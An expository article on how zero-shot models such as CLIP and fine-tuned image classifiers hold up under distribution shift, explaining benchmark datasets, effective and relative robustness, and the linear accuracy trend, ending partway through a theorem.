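# Robustness to distribution shift: zero-shot foundation models compared with fine-tuned models

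## Zero-shot models, fine-tuned models and shifted data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier may identify animals correctly in photographs from one set of forest cameras but do worse at a new site, where the species are the same and the light and background differ. The usual test does not detect this drop in accuracy, because the test images come from the same source as the training images.

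Someone who needs an image classifier can train a model on labelled images collected for the task, or use a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data with no single task in view) as it is. A compromise is to train the foundation model further on the task's images. The data in use often differ from the test set, so choosing among these options requires knowing each model's test accuracy, how much accuracy it keeps on different data, and whether further training makes the foundation model lose abilities it had before.

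Much of the research on this question uses CLIP, a model for images and text that OpenAI released in 2021. Google's ALIGN and BASIC are similar models.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the public internet, each paired with its accompanying text, without sorting the images into classes. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with the words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

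CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (its embedding), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, a number that is high when the two point the same way. Training proceeds in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. Within a batch there are N² possible combinations of an image and a caption, of which only N are real pairs, and training pushes the similarity of the real pairs up and that of the other N² − N down. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

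−log [ exp(T · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(T · s(i, j)) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and T is a scale factor that the model learns along with its weights. This is the ordinary loss for a classification problem, with the captions of the batch as the classes. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images, and the total is the average of the two. The name for this procedure is contrastive training, since a caption only has to fit its image better than the other captions do.

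Radford and colleagues chose a contrastive loss because it made training more efficient. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occur, regardless of order. Replacing the simpler model's word prediction with the contrastive loss made learning a further four times as efficient.

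### Classifying without task data

To use CLIP on a task with k classes, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and runs the k captions through the text encoder once. A new image goes through the image encoder, and the predicted class is the one whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. The term can mislead because in older computer vision work it meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training, whereas CLIP's training data presumably included many captioned images of lemons.

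Bare class names make worse captions than short sentences, partly because the texts in CLIP's training data are rarely single words and partly because names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird. In Radford and colleagues' tests, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. Anyone who chooses the wording by checking it against labelled test images is using task data, which zero-shot classification is meant to avoid.

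The procedure has a simple algebraic form. Write g(x) for the embedding of image x, a vector of length d, and set the k caption embeddings side by side as the columns of a d × k matrix W. The k similarities are then

f(x) = g(x)ᵀW

The last layer of an ordinary image classifier also computes its scores as weighted sums of the features below it. Its weights are learned from labelled images, whereas the zero-shot model's text encoder computes them from a description of each class. After that, the text encoder can be set aside, leaving a standard classifier with sensible starting weights that can be trained further. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) use the zero-shot model as this starting point in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*.

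### Linear probes and end-to-end fine-tuning

A model can be trained further in two ways. A linear probe freezes the image encoder and trains only W on the task's labelled images, so it is limited to weighting and combining the features that pretraining produced. End-to-end fine-tuning can change every weight, including the encoder's, so it can also alter the features. Both methods can minimize the same objective, which is the classification loss summed over the labelled examples plus a regularization penalty on the weights.

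Radford and colleagues used probes to compare CLIP with other models, partly because probes need little tuning and they had 1,782 combinations of 66 models and 27 datasets to fit. Their more principled reason was that end-to-end fine-tuning can repair poor features and so hide a failure to learn good ones in pretraining. That repair is useful to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, and earlier studies they cite found end-to-end fine-tuning more accurate than probes on most image datasets. Papers often use "fine-tuning" for both procedures, as Wortsman and colleagues do, so it can be unclear which one a claim about fine-tuned models concerns.

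### Natural and synthetic shift

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides distribution shifts by how the test images were produced. A synthetic shift modifies existing images by adding noise, blur or simulated fog, or by making the small, calculated pixel changes that produce adversarial examples. A natural shift uses only unmodified images, and the change comes from who took them, where, when and in what style.

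Synthetic shifts are convenient because they are precisely defined and can be applied to any image, but Taori and colleagues found that robustness to them is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) argued that the two are less separate, since some ways of distorting training images helped with both artificial corruptions and real artworks, though they did little for a change of country. Neither finding justifies substituting a synthetic test for a natural one. The work on CLIP has concentrated on natural shifts, which Wortsman and colleagues consider more representative of real use when nobody is attacking the model.

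### The test sets

Most of these experiments use ImageNet as the reference distribution, which supplies both the task-specific model's training data and the unshifted test set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, and 50,000 validation images that researchers commonly use as the test set. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and kept those that crowd workers confirmed as showing the class. The following datasets supply the shifted data.

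- ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it from Flickr images of a similar period, with the original labelling instructions.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, among them paintings, toys, embroidery and tattoos, which Hendrycks and colleagues collected for the paper just mentioned.
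- ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) describes how its makers searched Google for "sketch of" each class name and, where too few usable drawings turned up, added flipped and rotated copies.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong.
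- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames in 30 and 24 broad classes. Researchers either test a model on one chosen frame per clip or take its worst answer among the neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to a person.
- WILDS is a collection drawn from practical tasks. Its iWildCam set has wildlife photographs and its FMoW set satellite images, both with geographic shifts, and Camelyon17 has images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals.

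These sets differ in kind as well as in difficulty. ImageNetV2 is meant to match ImageNet, ImageNet-R deliberately changes the style of the images, and ImageNet-A was built to be hard for ResNet-50. The WILDS sets come with their own training data, so ImageNet is not their reference distribution. Where a shifted set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, a fair comparison restricts ImageNet to those classes too, as Taori and colleagues did. Even then, the raw drop in accuracy is of little use for comparing two models whose accuracy on the reference distribution differs, so a separate measure, effective robustness, is needed.

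### Human accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

A model may score lower on a shifted set because the new images are harder for anyone or their labels are worse, rather than because the model lacks robustness. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five people. They first trained on ImageNet's fine distinctions, which include 118 breeds of dog, and then labelled 2,000 images in shuffled order, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2. Because many images show several things, an answer counted as correct if it matched any label that reviewers had accepted for that image.

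Each of the five human labellers had accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 within one percentage point of each other, while every model's accuracy dropped by 5 to 8 points. The most accurate person scored 97.3% on ImageNet and 96.5% on ImageNetV2, against 84.2% and 75.7% for ResNet-50. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a classifier can avoid the drop, since people do, and this puts the fault with the models. The labellers co-wrote the paper, and three of them had reviewed the test images before, though they stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had never seen the images and showed the same pattern. With 1,000 images per set, a human drop of one or two points could go unnoticed, but a drop of five points is unlikely to.

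Two other analyses dispute how much of the accuracy drop is due to the models. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the original test set using selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that a picture shows its class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ten workers per image give a noisy estimate, and that the noise biases the match. The Flickr candidates included more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did, so a candidate with a high estimate was more often a doubtful picture that had scored well by chance. When they measured again with 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in model accuracy remained unexplained.

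That makes ImageNetV2 somewhat harder than its makers intended. The added difficulty does not fully explain the models' drop in accuracy, because the five labellers also labelled ImageNetV2 images and their accuracy barely fell.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to the scoring. They count more than one valid label in about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, against 16% in ImageNet, so accepting only one correct answer penalises good predictions more often on the newer set. Across 315 models, the drop under that rule was roughly 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, it shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was below one point. However, the extra labels for the two sets come from separate projects, and more generous labelling of ImageNetV2 would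 by itself narrow the gap. Shankar's team labelled both sets and, as Anzaku and colleagues report, found several valid labels in 30.0% and 34.4% of images, a much smaller difference. Anzaku and colleagues also still find a gap when they compare images with the same number of labels. The raw drop on ImageNetV2 therefore overstates the models' loss of accuracy, probably by a good deal, but doesn't come entirely from the scoring.

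There is less evidence of human accuracy on the other datasets. The ImageNet-A paper estimates that the research team's own graduate students reach about 90%. For the rest, the argument is mostly that people checked the labels, so a correct answer should be possible.

### "Out-of-distribution" and models trained on the web

Many papers call the reference distribution "in-distribution" and the shifted one "out-of-distribution". These terms suit a model trained only on ImageNet, whose annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so a sketch of a lemon is outside its training distribution. The terms fit less well for a model trained on 400 million web images, which almost certainly include sketches, toys and cartoons. The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also came from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues faced a similar problem with an earlier model pretrained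 on a billion Instagram images. The pretraining could help on ImageNet-R, but they did not attribute this to pretraining itself, because Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

The term "in-distribution" is also misleading here, because a zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet's training set. Wortsman and colleagues therefore avoid both "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". "Reference" and "shifted" describe a dataset's role in a comparison without implying what a given model has already seen. What a model has seen matters when explaining a good result. A zero-shot model has had no chance to learn quirks specific to ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues caution that it can still exploit misleading regularities that its pretraining data share with the test sets. For example, if cows mostly stand on grass in images across the web, a model can rely on the grass to identify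 cows and appear robust on every test set drawn from the web.

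## Measuring robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Suppose classifier A scores 80% on the reference test set and 75% on the shifted one, while classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points between the two test sets, while A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues use this pair to show why shifted accuracy alone does not measure robustness. Reference accuracy is a confounder because classifiers that do better on the reference set usually do better on shifted images too, so a high shifted score may only mean that a classifier is good in general. B's extra ten points on the reference set brought only one extra point on the shifted set, and Taori and colleagues would call A more robust.

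Comparing the drops gives the same answer here, but it isn't reliable in general, because the usual drop depends on a model's accuracy. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how accurate ordinary models with 80% and 90% accuracy on the original distribution would be under the shift. Such estimates are possible because ordinary models follow a regular trend, which Recht and colleagues found when they built ImageNetV2.

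### The trend on ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues wanted to check for overfitting. For almost ten years, researchers had tuned and compared models on the same ImageNet test images, so later models might have adapted to those particular images. If they had, their gains should have shrunk on new ones. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points while the ranking of the models barely changed. ImageNet accuracies in the experiment ranged from 21% to 83%, and the new scores closely followed a straight line:

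ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 · ImageNet accuracy − 20.2%

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) counts 66 models in a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy. The slope of the fitted line has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet, from which the line predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2, and its actual ImageNetV2 accuracy was 67.0%.

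A slope above 1 means that more accurate models lose less accuracy on the new test set. The effect was stronger in a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, where the slope was 1.69. A model that scored 85.6% on the original CIFAR-10 test set lost 12.5 points on the new one, and a model that scored 98.4% lost 2.9. Ranking models by their drop would therefore make the more accurate ones look more robust, even when their accuracy alone predicts the smaller drop.

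The height of the line depends on how researchers select the test images. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, varying how strongly crowd workers had to agree on an image's class. Compared with ImageNet, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points, yet on each set the models stayed close to a line. Measuring a model against the line therefore removes much of the effect of difficulty that all models share. Engstrom and colleagues' correction to the raw drop on ImageNetV2 matters much less for this comparison.

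Recht and colleagues also describe a simple way in which a line could arise, though they stress that it is not meant as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty d, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² within a test set. Each classifier has a single level of skill s, and it labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

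accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ (the probit transform) leaves (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. A classifier has the same skill on both test sets, so the transformed accuracies on one set are a linear function of those on the other. With subscript 1 for the reference set and 2 for the shifted set, the slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and the intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). Harder images (a larger μ₂) lower the line but keep it straight. A classifier well above the line would need more skill on shifted images than on reference images, but in this account each classifier has only one s. The line is straight only after the transform, and the real accuracies did fit a line better on the probit scale than as plain percentages.

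### Computing effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the trend to define effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the baseline trend predicts for it. The calculation has six steps.

1. Collect baseline models trained only on the reference data, without any technique meant to make them robust. Taori and colleagues used 78 such models for ImageNet. The fit needs many models with widely spread accuracies, and Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, obtain the spread by training some models on only part of the data.
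2. Match the classes, so that both accuracies cover only those that the two test sets share.
3. Transform every accuracy x, written as a fraction, by logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies of the baseline models by least squares, which gives a slope w and an intercept b. Converted back to accuracies, the baseline trend is β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the inverse of the logit.
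5. For the model f under study, compute ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(reference accuracy of f).
6. Add confidence intervals, both for the accuracies, which come from a limited number of images, and for the line, which comes from a limited number of models. Taori and colleagues put 99.5% Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard choice for proportions, around each accuracy. For the line they drew from the baseline models with replacement 1,000 times, refitted it each time, and used the spread of the results as a 95% band.

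The logit plays the same role as the probit, and Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best linear fits. A line fitted to plain percentages can predict impossible accuracies near the ends of the scale. Recht and colleagues' formula, for instance, gives a negative ImageNetV2 accuracy to any model below about 18% on ImageNet, whereas β stays between 0 and 100%. The logit also stretches the scale near its ends. It turns 50%, 90% and 99% into 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so going from 90% to 99%, which removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, counts for about as much as going from 50% to 90%.

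A model on the baseline trend has ρ = 0. A positive ρ means the model does better on the shifted set than ordinary models with the same reference accuracy, but its accuracy may still be much lower there than on the reference set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes a stricter ideal, in which a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should also reach 75% on ImageNetV2, since people can.

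### Relative robustness

Effective robustness can rise simply because the prediction has fallen. A training technique that lowers a model's reference accuracy also lowers β, so ρ may go up even though the model now gets fewer images right on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If f is the original model and f′ the same model after an intervention,

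τ(f′) = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

They consider an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

Researchers hoped that adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, would make its answers stable across neighbouring video frames, where the changes are also small. Taori and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, using the worst answer among neighbouring frames. The average ρ was 4.3 points, meaning that these models lost less accuracy between a single frame and its neighbours than the trend predicted. But an ordinary ResNet-50 still gave more correct answers on the difficult frames, so the average τ was −8.5 points.

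Relative robustness has the opposite weakness, because τ can be positive with no change in ρ. This happens when a larger network or longer training raises shifted accuracy by moving a model along the baseline trend. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) therefore describes the ideal model as one with both high effective robustness and high shifted accuracy. For fine-tuning, the original model in the formula for τ is the zero-shot model. A zero-shot model often has no original model to compare it with, so studies of its robustness rely on ρ and shifted accuracy.

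### An invented example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the baseline models for a task give w = 0.9 and b = −0.5. A zero-shot model scores 76% on the reference test set and 70% on the shifted one. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153, and 0.9 · 1.153 − 0.5 = 0.537. Applying expit gives 0.631, so a baseline model with the same reference accuracy would score 63.1% on the shifted set. The zero-shot model's effective robustness is 70 − 63.1 = +6.9 points.

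Fine-tuning the model on the reference data then raises its accuracy to 86% on the reference data and 76% on the shifted data. The same calculation now predicts 75.7% on the shifted data, so the model's effective robustness is +0.3 percentage points. The table also includes classifiers A and B, measured against the same line.

| Model | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness (ρ) |
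|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76% | 70% | 63.1% | +6.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 86% | 76% | 75.7% | +0.3 |
| Classifier A | 80% | 75% | 67.9% | +7.1 |
| Classifier B | 90% | 76% | 81.4% | −5.4 |

Fine-tuning has a relative robustness of +6 points here, so the fine-tuned model is a better choice than the zero-shot one for anyone who expects images like those in the shifted set. But it has lost almost all of its effective robustness, and on shifted images it is now hardly better than an ordinary model with 86% reference accuracy. If it had kept the full 6.9 points at its new reference accuracy, it would have scored about 82.5% on the shifted set. A report that fine-tuning "reduces robustness" can therefore be correct even when shifted accuracy has risen, and readers need both relative and effective robustness to know what happened.

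Equal values of ρ can also mean different things at different accuracies. At 76% reference accuracy, a model with no drop would have a ρ of 12.9 points, so the zero-shot model has closed just over half of that gap. At 86%, a model with no drop would have a ρ of only 10.3 points. As reference accuracy approaches 100%, there is less room above the line, so a small ρ may be most of what is possible.

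### The testbed of 2020

Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, most of them synthetic corruptions at various strengths. The baseline trend fitted the natural shifts well. The share of variance it explained (r²) was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust.

The testbed included 86 models that used techniques intended to increase robustness, such as adversarial training, distorted training images or a modified architecture. Almost none of these techniques helped consistently on natural shifts. One ResNet-50 was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which both distort training images. It averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its effective robustness was −0.08 points on ImageNetV2 but +10.2 points on ImageNet-R.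 Effective robustness therefore depends on both the model and the shift, and a claim that a model "is robust" is incomplete without the name of the shifted test set.

Training on much more data than ImageNet contains was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. The highest ρ was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Models pretrained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, had a ρ of 1.1, because its accuracy dropped 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M had a ρ of −0.23. The testbed's five models from Google's BiT family, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, also had negative ρ.

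Gains this small are hard to distinguish from the scatter among ordinary models. GoogLeNet, which had no extra data, had a ρ of +1.0, and an ordinary Wide ResNet-101 had −0.9. The Instagram result is more convincing than a single high value because four models of different sizes all had values between 1.3 and 1.6. The record gain of 2.1 points brought little practical benefit because that ResNet-152 scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about two points less than an ordinary ResNet-152. With a slope slightly above 1, this loss roughly cancels the gain on ImageNetV2.

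Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone made the difference by training models on between a half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but the models stayed on the baseline trend. The experiment only covered sets smaller than ImageNet, so it could not show that larger datasets never help, but it did suggest that adding more of the same kind of data would not be enough. At the time, they expected that robustness to natural shifts would probably require new algorithms. Zero-shot CLIP appeared the following year, and Wortsman and colleagues describe it as the first method with consistent, substantial effective robustness across the ImageNet shifts.

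### The bend on ImageNet-A

Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not follow a single linear trend with accuracy on ImageNet. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, ImageNet-A accuracy climbs steeply. Among the most accurate models in the testbed, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

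The bend comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images. They removed the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly and those for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. This selection forces ResNet-50's accuracy to almost zero, however well it classifies dragonflies in general. Other models tend to fail on the same pictures, so weaker networks score near zero too. Stronger networks don't share all of ResNet-50's mistakes, so accuracy rises quickly as networks improve beyond it. The selection thus made the images hard for models up to a certain strength, instead of making them equally harder for all models.

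For ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues fitted one line below ResNet-50's accuracy and another above it. A single line would run too high near the bend and too low at the top, so a strong but ordinary model would appear to have effective robustness. Even with two lines, ρ is sensitive to small errors because the upper line is steep. If a model's reference accuracy is off by half a point, the prediction moves by 4 points or more. A high ρ on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same value on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of their comparisons because it behaves differently.

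### Errors that spoil the measure

Since ρ is the difference between a measured accuracy and the accuracy predicted by the baseline trend, any error in the trend causes an error in ρ. If there are only a handful of baseline models, or many with similar accuracy, a few unusual ones can change the slope of the line. The baseline should also exclude models trained on extra data, because they can pull the line towards the models being evaluated. Small test sets add noise too. The 95% interval for a single accuracy is up to about one percentage point either way on ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images, and can be wider on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which has 1,109, and YTBB-Robust, which has 2,530.

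Few researchers train dozens of baseline models themselves. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), for instance, fits its line to accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected. This is sensible as long as the new model is tested on the same images as the baselines. Taori and colleagues used a copy of ImageNetV2 saved with JPEG settings similar to ImageNet's, so a new model tested on the original files would be compared with baselines tested on slightly different images. *Interpreting CLIP* also averages a model's accuracy over the shifted sets before computing ρ. A single number is convenient but would hide differences like the ResNet-50's +10.2 on ImageNet-R and −0.08 on ImageNetV2.

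Mismatched classes can produce a large ρ for a model with no effective robustness. In the invented example, suppose the 76% was the zero-shot model's accuracy over all the reference classes, while the shifted set and the baseline used only some of them. If the model scores 82% on the shared classes, the correct prediction is 70.4%, and its effective robustness is −0.4 points instead of +6.9. Applying the same mismatch to every model causes less error, because the baseline is then fitted to mismatched accuracies too, which accounts for most of the effect. Taori and colleagues redrew their plots with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that their conclusions still held. Classes can correspond poorly even when their names match, which is the likely reason for the looser fit on YTBB-Robust.

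The line is least reliable outside the range of accuracies of the models used to fit it. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested the low end with three models of very low accuracy that were not used in the fit. The line predicted their accuracy fairly well on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but less well on ObjectNet, YTBB-Robust and ImageNet-A.

At high accuracy, the error makes the models under study look more robust than they are. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) evaluated nearly 1,000 models and found that the logit line fails at very high accuracy, where models trained with the ordinary classification loss did better on shifted data than the line predicted and came close to models trained on captions. A line fitted to less accurate models is therefore too low for the most accurate ones, and part of their apparent effective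 robustness comes from extrapolation. A baseline that includes ordinary models as accurate as the one under study avoids this problem.

The data must also meet two conditions. First, the baseline models must follow a clear trend on the shift in question, which they do not on every dataset. Second, the reference test set must be fair to models with different training data. Shi and colleagues argue that ImageNet fails this second condition when the comparison includes CLIP.

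## Checking that the accuracy trend holds

Least squares fits a line to any set of points, so researchers can calculate effective robustness (ρ) even when the baseline models follow no trend. If baseline models with equal reference accuracy differ widely in accuracy on the shifted data, a model ten points above the line may be no more unusual than many of them.

The simplest check for a trend is the R² of the line on the probit or logit scale. It is 1 when every model lies on the line and close to 0 when the line predicts no better than the average. R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. A scatter of two percentage points around the line gives a high R² for models between 20% and 90%, and a much lower one for models between 85% and 90%. The scatter in percentage points therefore matters too, because it determines how large ρ must be to stand out. Plotting the models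 can also reveal a bend, as on ImageNet-A, or separate groups of models that need separate lines.

Accuracy can be a poor measure for this plot when some classes are rare, because a model can ignore a rare class and still score well. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which looks for the trend in tabular data, therefore plots macro F1 scores instead. A class's F1 score combines the fraction of its members that the model finds with the fraction of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes, so each class counts equally.

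### Where the line fits

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues tested how widely the trend holds. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations of these models and of copies saved during training (checkpoints). The table gives R² on the probit scale for some of their dataset pairs.

| Reference data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newer reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
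| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | FMoW, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects (pose estimation) | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
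| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Fits this close are surprising given the older theory of learning under distribution shift. That theory bounds the difference between the two accuracies by some measure of distance between the two distributions:

|reference accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ distance

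For a large shift, this allows accuracy on the shifted data to fall anywhere in a wide band around equal accuracy on both datasets. The real models instead lie close to a line, often well below equal accuracy.

The accuracy trend can be much weaker on other ImageNet test sets than on ImageNetV2. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares models that learned their features without labels. Their ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, but only at about 0.6 (an R² of about 0.36 for a straight line) with their accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The bend on ImageNet-A probably explains part of the difference there, and the training methods may also differ in robustness. Even so, a baseline fitted to such models would give a much less certain ρ on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNetV2.

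### What moves a model along the line

Most ordinary changes to a model leave it on the line. Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings on CIFAR-10, evaluated networks after every pass through the data, and trained others on between 1% and 80% of the images. In each experiment, R² relative to the original line was 0.99. More data of the same kind or longer training raised both accuracies together. Older methods such as nearest neighbours and kernel machines followed the same line as neural networks. The pattern also held on CINIC-10, simulated fog, the rendered objects and satellite images. Partly trained networks can therefore provide the lower accuracies that a baseline needs.

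*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, found a similar result for model size. Larger versions of DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, lost less accuracy, but the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358 after controlling for reference accuracy. The larger models' better reference accuracy therefore explained their advantage, and size brought no further benefit.

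### What pretraining changes

Miller and colleagues found that whether a pretrained model leaves the line depends on the task. There is reason to expect it to, because it has learned from data outside the reference distribution. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, satellite images or wildlife photographs (iWildCam). Pretraining raised accuracy on both the reference and the shifted data in all three tasks. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned models stayed on the line of models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, they followed a different line, which also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning.

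Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may teach a network to recognise objects from many viewpoints, which would help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. They did not test this explanation. Effective robustness is also difficult to measure on iWildCam. The baseline should come from models trained only on the reference data, but the fit for those models has an R² of just 0.536, compared with 0.881 for the pretrained models.

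Miller and colleagues also tested pretrained models without fine-tuning. ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10, so they ran ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 images and allowed only predictions from the relevant classes. These zero-shot models formed a separate line, above the baseline and closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. This suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop, because models learn patterns that work better on CIFAR-10's own test images. The new line was still below equal accuracy, so part of the drop probably occurs because CIFAR-10.2 is harder for current models.

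Two CLIP models were only slightly above the baseline on CIFAR-10.2, and below the zero-shot ImageNet networks. CIFAR-10.2 closely reproduces CIFAR-10, so the accuracy drop is small and leaves little room above the baseline. Linear probes on CLIP generally deviated less from the baseline than zero-shot CLIP models did. Broad pretraining therefore does not guarantee a large ρ on every shift.

### A theorem that produces a line

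Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple artificial setting. There are two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each input x is a vector of d numbers. In the reference data, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction, so the classes are two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. The shift replaces μ and σ by

μ′ = κμ + λΔ and σ′ = γσ

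κ (α in the paper) scales the old difference between the classes, and γ scales the spread of the clouds. Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and λ (β in the paper) sets how far the class centres move in that direction. κ, γ and λ are all positive.

A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. It is correct when yθᵀx is positive, and this quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Its reference accuracy is therefore Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), and the probit transform leaves the fraction inside the brackets. Substituting μ′ and σ′ gives the transformed shifted accuracy:

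Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (κ/γ) · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + (λ/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line of slope κ/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how far θ happens to point along Δ. A model trained only on the reference data has no information about Δ, and in many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most

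(λ/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

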